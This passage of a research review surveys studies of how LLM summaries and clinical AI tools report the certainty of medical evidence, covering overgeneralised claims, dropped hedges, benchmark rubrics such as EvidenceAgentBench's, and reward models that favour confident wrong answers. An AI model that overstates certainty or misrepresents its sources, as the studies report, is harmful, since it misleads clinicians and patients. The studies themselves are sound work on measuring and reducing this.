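For the 100 full clinical reports, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected the summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they contained broad claims. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the LLMs' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

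The LLMs clearly did worse than the *Journal Watch* authors, but by less than the study's phrase "nearly five times more likely" suggests. That figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of percentages when the event is common. For the medical abstracts, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained a broad claim, compared with 20% of the originals. The percentage is 3.25 times as high, while the odds are 7.4 times as high.

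*Journal Watch* is also a demanding comparison because its authors are specialists writing for other doctors, while the LLMs received no information about their readers. Other human summaries are much weaker, including some from Cochrane. Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues (2016), in *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous with low adherence*, checked Cochrane's summaries for the public. Cochrane's standards required authors to address the quality of the evidence using GRADE. Of 1,562 summaries of reviews that had found any studies, 56% addressed the quality of the studies and only 11 (0.7%) mentioned GRADE. Some of the others may have given a rating without naming the system.

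An LLM can be better than people at describing the limitations of evidence in plain-language summaries. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o the abstracts of 18 recent reviews. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group then assessed its summaries and the published human ones without knowing who had written them. They found the limitations sufficiently described in 64% of assessments of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 36% of assessments of the human ones.

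However, ChatGPT-4o had an advantage. The researchers wrote a long prompt from Cochrane's guidance and refined it after early versions led ChatGPT-4o to omit content or change its meaning. They don't know whether the human authors followed the same guidance. The sample was small, and the two assessors were co-authors of the study. Even with the refined prompt, ChatGPT-4o's descriptions of limitations fell short in about a third of assessments. ChatGPT-4o was also one of the worst LLMs in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so whether it beats human authors depends heavily on the prompt, the task and the humans.

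### A wider set of errors

Summaries can also misreport a trial without broadening its claims. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, scored AI summaries of 200 completed trials on six dimensions. The trials came from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and covered cancer (146 trials), mental health (34) and type 2 diabetes (20). GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial once for clinicians, once for patients and once for payers such as insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries. The prompts prohibited information from outside the registry record.

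One annotator scored 51 of the summaries, giving 3 for a faithful summary, 2 for a minor problem and 1 for a clear violation.

| Dimension | What the annotator checked | Mean score | Bearing on certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Whether claims go beyond the trial data | 1.55 | Partial: mixes overstatement with fabrication |
| Factual accuracy | Effect sizes, percentages and p-values | 2.29 | None: concerns wrong or invented numbers |
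| Selective reporting | Balance of favourable and unfavourable findings | 2.71 | Indirect |
| Statistical integrity | Statistical significance and confidence intervals | 2.73 | Direct |
| Outcome coverage | Whether the main outcomes are present | Above 2.29 | Indirect |
| Risk and safety | Harms, in proportion | Above 2.29 | Indirect |

Williams reports means instead of rates, but the means limit the possible rates. The average of 1.55 for unsupported claims implies that between about 45% and 73% of the summaries must have contained a clear case. For statistical integrity, at most about 14% can have had a clear violation. The LLMs therefore added material much more often than they misreported statistics. Williams's example of an unsupported claim is an explanation, absent from the record, of how a drug works. Such an addition may be true, and it doesn't necessarily make the trial's result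 look more certain.

These figures are rough because they come from one annotator and 51 summaries. The scores for harms are especially hard to interpret because the LLMs received seven parts of the record, none of which was devoted to adverse events.

Williams then tried to reduce the errors by adding ten related research abstracts to each prompt. A small language model, rather than a person, scored the new summaries by estimating the probability that the registry record implied each sentence. The average probability rose by 0.0125, from starting values between 0.16 and 0.25 depending on the LLM. The share of sentences that the record probably implied rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about one more such sentence for every ten summaries of eight sentences.

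With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even this small change was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). But on the 51 annotated summaries, the automatic score had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06), so the improvement doesn't show that the extra abstracts reduced the most common error.

### Whether current models still do this

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and developers have since released several generations. There seems to be no full replication on the leading models of late 2026. Grawitch ran the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the same generalisations did not reliably appear. However, Grawitch used only one text, Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and calls the test anecdotal.

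Other evidence suggests that the tendency persists. Peters and colleagues asked their participants, and two LLMs, how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Among the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 26 of 50 runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in two.

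Two studies from late 2026 cover newer models but not medical summaries. In one, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), LLMs searched for sources and wrote reports on general research questions. A second LLM then checked whether each conclusion was stronger or broader than the cited sources warranted. It judged 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions to be materially overstated, depending on the set of questions, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

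*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether LLMs would state that nobody had studied a topic. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 new research questions to be unstudied, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models given identical papers, the more capable ones judged better but had a larger gap between what they could judge and what they reported. More capable models may therefore not write more faithful summaries, although neither study asked an LLM to summarize a trial report.

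### Counts of missing ratings

Almost nobody has directly counted how often LLM summaries leave out a GRADE rating or the strength of a recommendation. Most of the texts in these studies could not have shown this, because single trials and registry records normally have no GRADE rating. The sentence-rewriting experiments by Belem and colleagues test the wording of certainty but not formal ratings, and *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) scores agents on evidence synthesis, a broader task than summarising a text.

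*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* comes closer, because it studies how GPT-5 conveys guideline statements. It notes that earlier studies found LLM answers largely consistent with guidelines, including on when to repeat a colonoscopy. But agreement about what to do doesn't show that the answers conveyed the strength of the recommendations. The Cochrane comparison has the most relevant percentage for summaries, but its checklist covered limitations in general, so a summary could pass without giving a certainty rating for each outcome.

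A direct count would be simple to design. Jelicic Kadic and colleagues have already done a version for human authors, and researchers could run the same kind of check on LLM summaries of Cochrane reviews and GRADE guidelines, where the correct ratings are known.

### Which rates can be compared

Researchers can disagree about whether the same sentence overstates a finding. Suppose a review states that the invented drug "may reduce strokes" and a summary changes this to "reduces strokes". Peters and Chin-Yee would record no change, because both versions are broad claims in the present tense, but Tang and colleagues would call it a certainty illusion. If a trial report instead states that the drug "reduced strokes" and the summary says it "may reduce strokes", Peters and Chin-Yee would count an overgeneralisation, because they included hedged claims, though many readers would find the summary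 more cautious than its source.

The studies also use different denominators. Peters and Chin-Yee counted summaries with at least one broad claim, whereas Singha Roy and colleagues counted individual conclusions. If an LLM broadened 10% of claims at random, 41% of its five-claim summaries and 65% of its ten-claim summaries would contain at least one. Longer summaries can therefore look worse on Peters and Chin-Yee's measure even if each claim is equally reliable.

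Comparisons within a study are safer. Every LLM in Peters and Chin-Yee's table summarised the same 100 abstracts, and the summaries were coded under the same rules, so differences in the texts can't explain the gap between 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for Llama 3.3. Differences in settings could still explain part of it, and neither figure estimates how often a summary would mislead a clinician.

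## How well do AI tools that search the literature report certainty?

AI tools that search the literature may never find the review or guideline that contains a certainty rating, or they may find only individual studies and have to judge the certainty themselves. Neither problem arises when an LLM receives a text to summarise. In the most direct test so far, LLMs that found the right review nearly always gave roughly the right rating, but they worded the finding too strongly in about a fifth of answers. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on the tools that clinicians use most.

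### A test built on new Cochrane reviews

The test is *EvidenceAgentBench*, which Abdurrahman Gumus, a computer engineer at Isparta University of Applied Sciences in Türkiye, released in November 2026. It contains 65 questions drawn from 50 Cochrane reviews that first appeared between July and October 2026. One question is whether counselling, with nicotine replacement and support after discharge, helps adults in hospital for psychiatric treatment to stop smoking. In the review, patients who received this help were 1.81 times as likely as others to be abstinent at six months (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.47), but the certainty of the evidence was low, so a faithful answer needs to include the word "may".

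Gumus gave the questions to four agents, LLMs that can run searches and read the results over many steps before they answer. All four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran on a single laptop. The agents could search PubMed and Europe PMC, two free databases of medical research, and read abstracts. Gumus instructed them to give a bottom line, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the GRADE certainty and the reasons for it, the harms, and the sources.

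In the "open" condition, agents could find the Cochrane review itself. Each agent answered all 65 questions three times, for 780 runs in total. In the "clean-room" condition, Gumus hid every Cochrane review and blocked anything published after the date of the reviewers' search, so the agents had to reach a conclusion from the earlier research. Each agent attempted 40 of the questions once in this condition.

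Another LLM, the judge, scored the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The table shows how often the agents lost points or incurred a penalty on each criterion in the open condition. Each range runs from the best agent to the worst.

| Criterion | Points | Share of open runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect matches the review's | +3 | 3–7% |
| Estimate and confidence interval match | +2 | 13–17% |
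| GRADE certainty is within one level of the review's | +2 | 2–4% |
| Wording matches the exact certainty level | +1 | 19–33% |
| Gives a reason why the reviewers lowered the rating | +1 | 3–7% |
| Cites at least two relevant sources that the agent retrieved | +2 | 9–18% |
| Reports the harms consistently with the review | +1 | 11–21% |
| Cites a source that the agent never retrieved | −6 | About 1% |
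| Cites an irrelevant source as support | −4 | 1–8% |
| Overstates certainty by more than one level, or presents the effect as proven | −3 | 0–1% |
| Recommends treatment for a specific patient, or strays from the question | −3 | 0–1% |
| Refuses to answer | −2 | 0–1% |

The score is a fraction of the points available, and it can't fall below zero:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ maximum points

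A question with all seven positive criteria has a maximum score of 12. An answer that gets everything right except matching its wording to the certainty, such as "the drug reduces strokes (low certainty)", scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the reviewers rated the evidence very low, an otherwise perfect answer that rates it moderate and says the drug "probably" works loses 2 points for the level and 1 for the wording. It also incurs the 3-point penalty because it overstates the certainty by two levels, which leaves 6/12, or 0.50. Gumus counted any score below 0.6 as a failure, so only the first answer passes.

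### The right rating beside the wrong verb

In the open condition, 96% to 98% of runs gave a certainty level within one step of the reviewers'. That margin is generous, since "moderate" counts as a match for low-certainty evidence. The agents had explicit instructions to state a level, so the figure doesn't show how often a tool would mention certainty unprompted.

The agents did much worse at matching their wording to the certainty rating. Every agent lost the point for wording more often than any other point, and in 92% of the runs that lost it, the answer named an acceptable certainty level but didn't phrase the effect to match. Because the agents had to give the bottom line first, a clinician who stopped there would see a claim that reads as high certainty and miss the low rating later in the answer.

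Claude Sonnet, an LLM that was not one of the four agents, compared the opening statement of each of these answers with the wording that the review's rating called for. In the open condition, 78% were too strong (about one in five of all open answers), 15% were too weak, and most of the rest hedged in other words. The agents failed to convey the certainty most often on low-certainty questions (48% of runs) and moderate-certainty questions (29%), where a hedge mattered, compared with 10% on high-certainty questions. The rate was only 5% for very low certainty, perhaps because "the evidence is very uncertain" is hard to turn into a plain claim by accident.

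Some of these errors are debatable. Across both conditions, 92 of the 202 answers with too-strong wording stated plainly that a treatment makes "little or no difference", and Gumus leaves it to physicians to decide whether such answers should lose the point. There is a good case that they should, because a treatment might still work even if low-certainty evidence suggests no difference, and a clinician who reads that it makes no difference may stop considering it.

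The scoring makes this easy to overlook. The agents' mean scores in the open condition ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, partly because the wording is worth only 1 point in 12. The larger penalty for overclaiming almost never applied, even though a plain statement expresses high certainty under GRADE. In one clean-room run, the agent called the evidence high-certainty and asserted little or no difference, although the reviewers had found the effect very uncertain. Later in the answer, it described the certainty as low to very low. The judge accepted the second description, and the answer passed with 0.75.

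### Whether the agent reads the review

In the open condition, the agents read the Cochrane review before giving 639 of their answers, and 15 of those (2.3%) failed. Of the 114 answers for which they never retrieved the review, 34 (29.8%) failed. For another 16, they retrieved it but didn't read it. In one of the failures, an agent read a 2020 Cochrane review but didn't look for the newer reviews listed in its record as now covering the question. It reported low certainty, whereas the current review had high certainty of no difference.

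Gumus did not control which runs found the review, so the questions where agents missed it may also have been harder to answer. But for 42 questions, some runs found the review and others did not, and on those questions scores were 0.32 higher when the agent had read it.

All 15 answers behind the 2.3% would have passed without the penalties for citations. But in 114 of the 639 answers (18%), the agent had read the review and still worded its conclusion too strongly, so the agents were less faithful than the 2.3% suggests. Better searching would prevent most of the outright failures but leave much of the overstatement.

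An agent could also pass a question on one run and fail it on another. Depending on the agent, all three runs passed on between 71% and 89% of questions, so a clinician who has checked one good answer can't assume the next will also be good.

These results have large caveats. Gumus drafted the rubrics from the reviews' abstracts, and physicians are still reviewing them. No physician has graded an answer yet, though Gumus has set aside 52 for blinded grading. The share of lost wording points was almost the same with a second LLM judge from a different model family (28%, against 26% with the first), but both LLMs may make the same mistakes. Most importantly, Gumus tested no leading commercial model, though the software would accept one, so somebody else could run the same questions.

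### When the LLM has to weigh the studies

The clean-room condition removes the reviewers' rating, and scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Part of the fall has little to do with judgement, because in 43 of 160 runs the agent was still searching when it reached its limit of 40 messages and never answered. Gumus doubled the limit and reran three agents on the 24 questions where an agent had run out of messages. Scores rose by about 0.29 for two of them and by less for the third, but all three stayed well below their scores in the open condition.

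The answers that did appear often understated certainty. Claude Opus 5.5 classified a sample of transcripts deliberately chosen to include many low scores. Of 17 failed clean-room answers, 10 gave a certainty below the reviewers' rating and only two overclaimed. Gumus doesn't treat the understatements as clear mistakes, because the agents accurately reported what the evidence available to them showed. The reviewers had read full reports and pooled the data, while the agents had abstracts. A clinician would still get a lower rating than the reviewers gave.

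Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested LLMs without asking them to search for studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, an LLM received the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion, as full texts where these were freely available and as abstracts otherwise. It then had to choose one of five answers: the outcome is higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the effect is uncertain, or the data are insufficient.

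Of 25 LLMs, DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers most often, on 62.4% of questions (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%). GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Clinicians working under a time limit did better, but even the best stayed below 75%, which suggests the task is hard for anyone who can't repeat the reviewers' full analysis.

The LLMs did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They tended to give a definite, plausible-looking answer. One question was whether starting HIV drug treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in patients who also have a fungal infection. One study found no significant difference and another found a significantly higher risk. The LLM answered "higher". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were few events, the confidence intervals were wide, and the people who diagnosed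 the reaction, which is a subjective judgement, knew which treatment each patient had received. These are all reasons to lower a rating under GRADE, but the LLM's answer did not take them into account.

The opposite mistake also occurred. Three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None of the trials found a significant difference in survival, so the LLM answered "no difference". When the reviewers pooled the trials, survival was better with continuous compressions (relative risk 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The LLM had in effect counted how many trials found a significant difference, but pooling can reveal an effect that each trial was too small to show.

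Accuracy rose steadily with the reviewers' certainty rating. Polzak and colleagues conclude that LLMs lack scepticism towards weak studies. That fits the HIV example, but weak evidence is also harder to interpret, so human readers would probably show some of the same pattern. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when every study agreed with the reviewers' conclusion and 41% when none did. However, the researchers decided which studies agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 itself to answer from each study alone, so a gap of this kind is partly a result of how they measured agreement.

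Three possible remedies made little difference. Prompting the LLM to describe each study's design and population and grade its evidence did not change the pattern. Versions of the LLMs with extra medical training did no better than the originals, and often did worse. Models designed to reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have improved.

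The LLMs were overconfident in MedEvidence but often too cautious in the clean-room runs. Differences between the tests could explain this apparent disagreement. Polzak and colleagues supplied the relevant studies and required a choice among five answers, while Gumus's agents had to find the studies and could explain that they had found too little. The clean-room agents were also newer, and the sample of their failures was small. Both tests still suggest that an LLM's own estimate of certainty is a poor substitute for the reviewers' rating.

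### Ratings from memory

An LLM without a search tool relies on what it retained from training. Wang and Chen (2025) tested how much information about certainty such a model retains in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*. They took 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2010 to 2025 and had GPT-4o write a question about each, with an answer and a label for the quality of the evidence. Two other OpenAI models then answered the questions without seeing the abstracts.

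| What the LLM had to give | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer (yes, no or no evidence) | 60.3% correct | 67.8% correct |
| The quality of the evidence | 32.1% correct | 38.8% correct |

GPT-5 identified the correct finding far more often than the correct quality label for the evidence. Random guessing among the five labels would score 20%. One label, "missing", meant that the abstract gave no rating, which an LLM can't reliably tell without seeing the abstract, so some of the errors don't reflect how well it understands the evidence. The answer key was also imperfect. When the researchers checked 100 question-and-answer pairs by hand, 86 were fully consistent with the abstract.

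GPT-5 performed worst when the reviewers had found too little evidence to answer. It identified 37% of those 1,054 cases, and when it replied "no evidence", it was right only 30% of the time.

Wang and Chen then retested GPT-5 on 500 questions it had answered wrongly, supplying abstracts with each question. With the abstract of the right review, GPT-5 corrected 79% of its answers. With up to three other abstracts from a PubMed search, it corrected 23%, and with irrelevant abstracts it corrected 10%, about what a second attempt would change by chance. Related research was much less useful than the review itself, as in Gumus's open condition. These percentages don't show whether the abstracts also corrected the quality labels.

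The study also covered the strength of recommendations, which the other benchmarks leave out. The American Heart Association sorts its recommendations into class 1 (strong), class 2a (moderate), class 2b (weak) and class 3 (no benefit, or harm). Wang and Chen asked for strength ratings from 1 to 5 for 2,581 of these recommendations. The average rating was above 4.0 for classes 1 and 3, just under 4.0 for class 2a and about 3.6 for class 2b.

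The ratings are in the right order, but they span a narrow range. A clinician who saw a rating of 3.6 out of 5 would be unlikely to guess that the recommendation was weak. The task may also have been easier than it sounds, because the association's phrasing indicates the class. For example, a test that the guideline calls "reasonable" belongs to class 2a. The LLM may have relied on this phrasing, which helps only if the text still includes it.

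### The tools that clinicians use

Many clinicians in the United States use OpenEvidence, a free service that searches medical literature and answers questions with citations. The company's estimates of the share of US physicians who use it range from 40% to almost two-thirds. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* the first large study of how the service is used. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study covered about 271 million questions from 952,008 clinicians (about 285 each), including 556,200 physicians, between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the same period.

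About a third of physicians' questions (33.1%) concerned treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Certainty ratings and recommendation strengths matter most for treatment questions. Nonalgorithmic reports that the share of questions from outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. A cardiologist might notice missing caveats in an answer about a heart drug, but would be less likely to notice them in an answer about skin disease.

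The study described what clinicians asked but did not measure whether the answers were correct. Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary for Swiss doctors, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the platform. These ties matter less for counts of questions than they would for claims about the quality of answers. Iamedicale adds that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so the tools' reliability on treatment is largely unknown.

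There has been a little independent testing of treatment answers. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence questions about drugs and published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. They found mistakes in its recommended dosing of a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). When asked about managing miscarriage, OpenEvidence also summarised research that did not apply.

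The dose is a factual error, but the miscarriage answer resembles the failures in AI summaries because it applied real research to a question the research didn't address. A reader who saw only the summary and a genuine citation would have little reason to suspect the mismatch. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's association of health librarians, says earlier research had largely overlooked the problem of inaccurate source summaries. The Wisconsin team chose specific questions to examine, so its findings show that these errors happen but not how often.

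Other evaluations have mostly checked whether the citations are real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported the claims attached to them. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, also found no invented citations, but it found errors of interpretation in answers whose citations were accurate. A real reference makes an answer easier to check, but the answer may still leave out the reference's caveats.

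OpenEvidence has also done well in some tests. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes studies in which it outperformed other tools, including one in which it was 95% accurate on the dosing of antipsychotic injections. Its technology has also changed since these evaluations. The Wisconsin paper was already out in June, so its errors come from an older version. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company announced three new models for clinicians in September 2026, and that another of its models, Darwin, achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. But each MedQA question has one correct option, so even a perfect score doesn't show how a model handles questions whose answers are uncertain or unknown.

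### General models against clinical tools

The best-known comparison appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute that followed. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference. They compared these with three general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models did better on all three of the study's measures.

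Two of the measures were MedQA and HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria. A panel of three LLMs assessed the answers. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that OpenAI, the developer of GPT-5.2, created HealthBench. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have seen the benchmark questions in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 assessed each answer without knowing which tool had produced it.

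Those physicians judged correctness, clarity, completeness, and safety, with no separate item for certainty of evidence. A physician might have marked an answer down as incomplete because it lacked a certainty rating, but we can't tell from the scores whether anyone did. None of the evaluations of clinical tools, including this one, appears to have compared the certainty stated in an answer with the certainty in its source, as Gumus did for the open-weight agents.

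Both companies rejected the findings. UpToDate objected that the sample was limited, that others could not reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The researchers had published their scoring criteria but only some of the questions. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

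OpenEvidence ranked first in a similar comparison reported in a later preprint. None of the preprint's authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped design and run the data collection and paid the physicians who assessed the answers. The ranking remains unsettled, with one contested study on each side.

The ranking may also be a poor guide to how well the tools report certainty. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that overall ratings by physicians favour general models because these models are more fluent and conversational. If she is right, adding qualifiers could lower a tool's score. "The drug reduces strokes" is shorter and clearer than "the drug may reduce strokes, but the evidence is of low certainty", and a physician rating clarity without the source at hand might reasonably prefer the first.

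## Why do language models drop or strengthen qualifiers?

Nobody has isolated the cause in summaries of medical evidence, but researchers have tested several candidates on related tasks. The explanations with the most direct evidence are that shortening a text removes qualifiers and that many abstracts already overstate their results. LLMs may also imitate confident writing or learn to sound decisive because training rewards it, though some training makes them too cautious instead. It is less clear whether LLMs detect how strong the evidence is but fail to express it.

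### How often rewriting changes certainty

The most detailed measurements come from Belem and colleagues, who had LLMs rewrite texts and compared the certainty of each new version with the original:

certainty difference = certainty of the output − certainty of the source

Changing "the drug may reduce strokes" to "the drug reduces strokes" makes the claim more certain, so the difference is positive. Certainty distortion is the percentage of pairs with a nonzero difference. If an LLM strengthened 30 of 100 sentences and weakened 10, its distortion would be 40%.

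The researchers had another LLM, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two versions of each text without knowing which was the original, and choose on a five-point scale which one stated its finding more confidently. It judged every pair twice, in opposite orders, and contradictory answers counted as a tie. To check these judgments, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs between them. The LLM's ratings correlated better with the human consensus than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). That makes it a reasonable substitute for one human rater, but the human raters agreed only weakly with each other, so small differences between the rates below mean little.

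The texts were 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which the researchers chose because they expressed uncertainty. The LLMs paraphrased both kinds, and also rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in plain language for a patient.

| LLM | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, in plain language |
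|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the LLMs raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were exceptions, roughly balanced on the scientific findings. On the X-ray sentences, Llama weakened claims more often than it strengthened them, while GPT-5.4 nano strengthened them three times as often as it weakened them. A heavily hedged sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose, so the researchers also compared equal-sized groups of the least and most certain findings. Every LLM except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain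 ones.

Larger models did not consistently reduce distortion. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of the news rewrites, fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano (46.1%). All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

The researchers then tested the LLMs on whole texts, including 500 academic abstracts from five fields, two of them medical. This test is closer to summarising evidence because one task was to condense an abstract into a single sentence. Depending on the LLM, between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures cover only claims that the judge could find in both versions, so they exclude findings that the LLM left out. Nobody has checked this version of the judge against human raters.

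Repeated paraphrasing raised the certainty of more and more of the X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, each made from the last. The share also kept rising for the other LLMs. The scientific findings changed mostly in the first paraphrase and then stayed about the same. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, which left more for later paraphrases to remove, but the researchers did not establish that this caused the difference.

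The drift from 20% to 40% in the radiology sentences may not apply to evidence summaries. A radiology sentence describes one patient's scan, and its "may" usually refers to a possible diagnosis. The scientific findings are closer to research evidence, and they did not show the same drift, although their distortion was higher from the start.

Randomness in an LLM's word choice does not explain the results. Greedy decoding, in which an LLM always picks the most likely next piece of text, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, however, setting the temperature to 0 made broad claims less common. The two studies measured different things, since a change of tense can broaden a claim without removing a hedge. Lowering the temperature is therefore not a reliable way to protect qualifiers.

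For the scientific findings, telling the LLMs to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty reduced average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but about four sentences in ten still changed. Clinicians act on one summary at a time, so they can still be misled even when the changes balance on average.

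### Shorter texts and confident genres

Qualifiers are easy to cut because a sentence is still grammatical without them and seems to keep its main point. For example, "In adults under 75, the drug may reduce strokes (low certainty)" can become "The drug reduces strokes". An LLM asked for a four-sentence summary has to leave out most of the source, and a certainty rating can look less essential than a result.

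Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, even after they accounted for the model and for changes in meaning. But among outputs within one word of the original's length, about half of the news rewrites from several models were still more certain than the source. General shortening therefore can't be the only cause, though the models may still have dropped single hedges, since deleting "may" changes the length by only one word.

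*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine with compressed versions. Compression tended to remove more conversational hedges than it added formal ones, though the effect varied with how the researchers compressed the text. Speech is full of hesitation that a careful editor might also cut, so this is weaker evidence that compression would remove a written "may" that stands for a GRADE rating.

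The kind of text an LLM is asked to write also affects how much it distorts findings. Science journalism favours confident language, and LLMs have learned from a lot of it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote news, they used phrases such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered", which present a tentative result as established. Their distortion was 27 and 15 percentage points higher, respectively, than when they paraphrased the same findings. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' voice ("We find"), and its distortion rose by only 7 points.

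Imitation of news stories can't be the full explanation either. The same judge found a change of certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news versions of these findings, far below the rate for any LLM. The comparison is rough because the journalists may have had other information and aims, but the LLMs were not just reproducing the average news story. They also distorted 37.5% to 64% of the findings when asked to paraphrase them with no mention of news.

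Views that LLMs picked up in training don't seem to explain why they strengthen some claims. The researchers asked the models how far they supported each scientific claim, and the answers had almost no correlation (about −0.1) with the changes in certainty.

### Training that rewards decisive answers

After an LLM has learned from text, developers usually train it further on ratings of its answers. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would choose, and developers adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher. If people mark down answers that sound unsure, the LLM will learn to sound sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a bias against uncertain language among human raters and argues that it makes LLMs reluctant to express uncertainty.

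Reward models are also biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. An ideal reward model would do the opposite, because with a hedge the reader at least gets a warning. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

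This shows that training could push an LLM towards certainty, but not that it causes the changes in summaries. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the writer's own doubt, whereas "the drug may reduce strokes" reports doubt in the source. An LLM could learn to avoid expressing its own doubt and still copy the source's doubt correctly. Researchers would need to compare summaries from the same LLM before and after this stage of training to test the explanation properly, and none of these studies did.

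Training on ratings can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images. After training on preferences derived from another LLM's ratings, the model used "appears to be" about twice as often and "seems to be" about four times as often. Whether training adds or removes qualifiers seems to depend on what the rater rewards.

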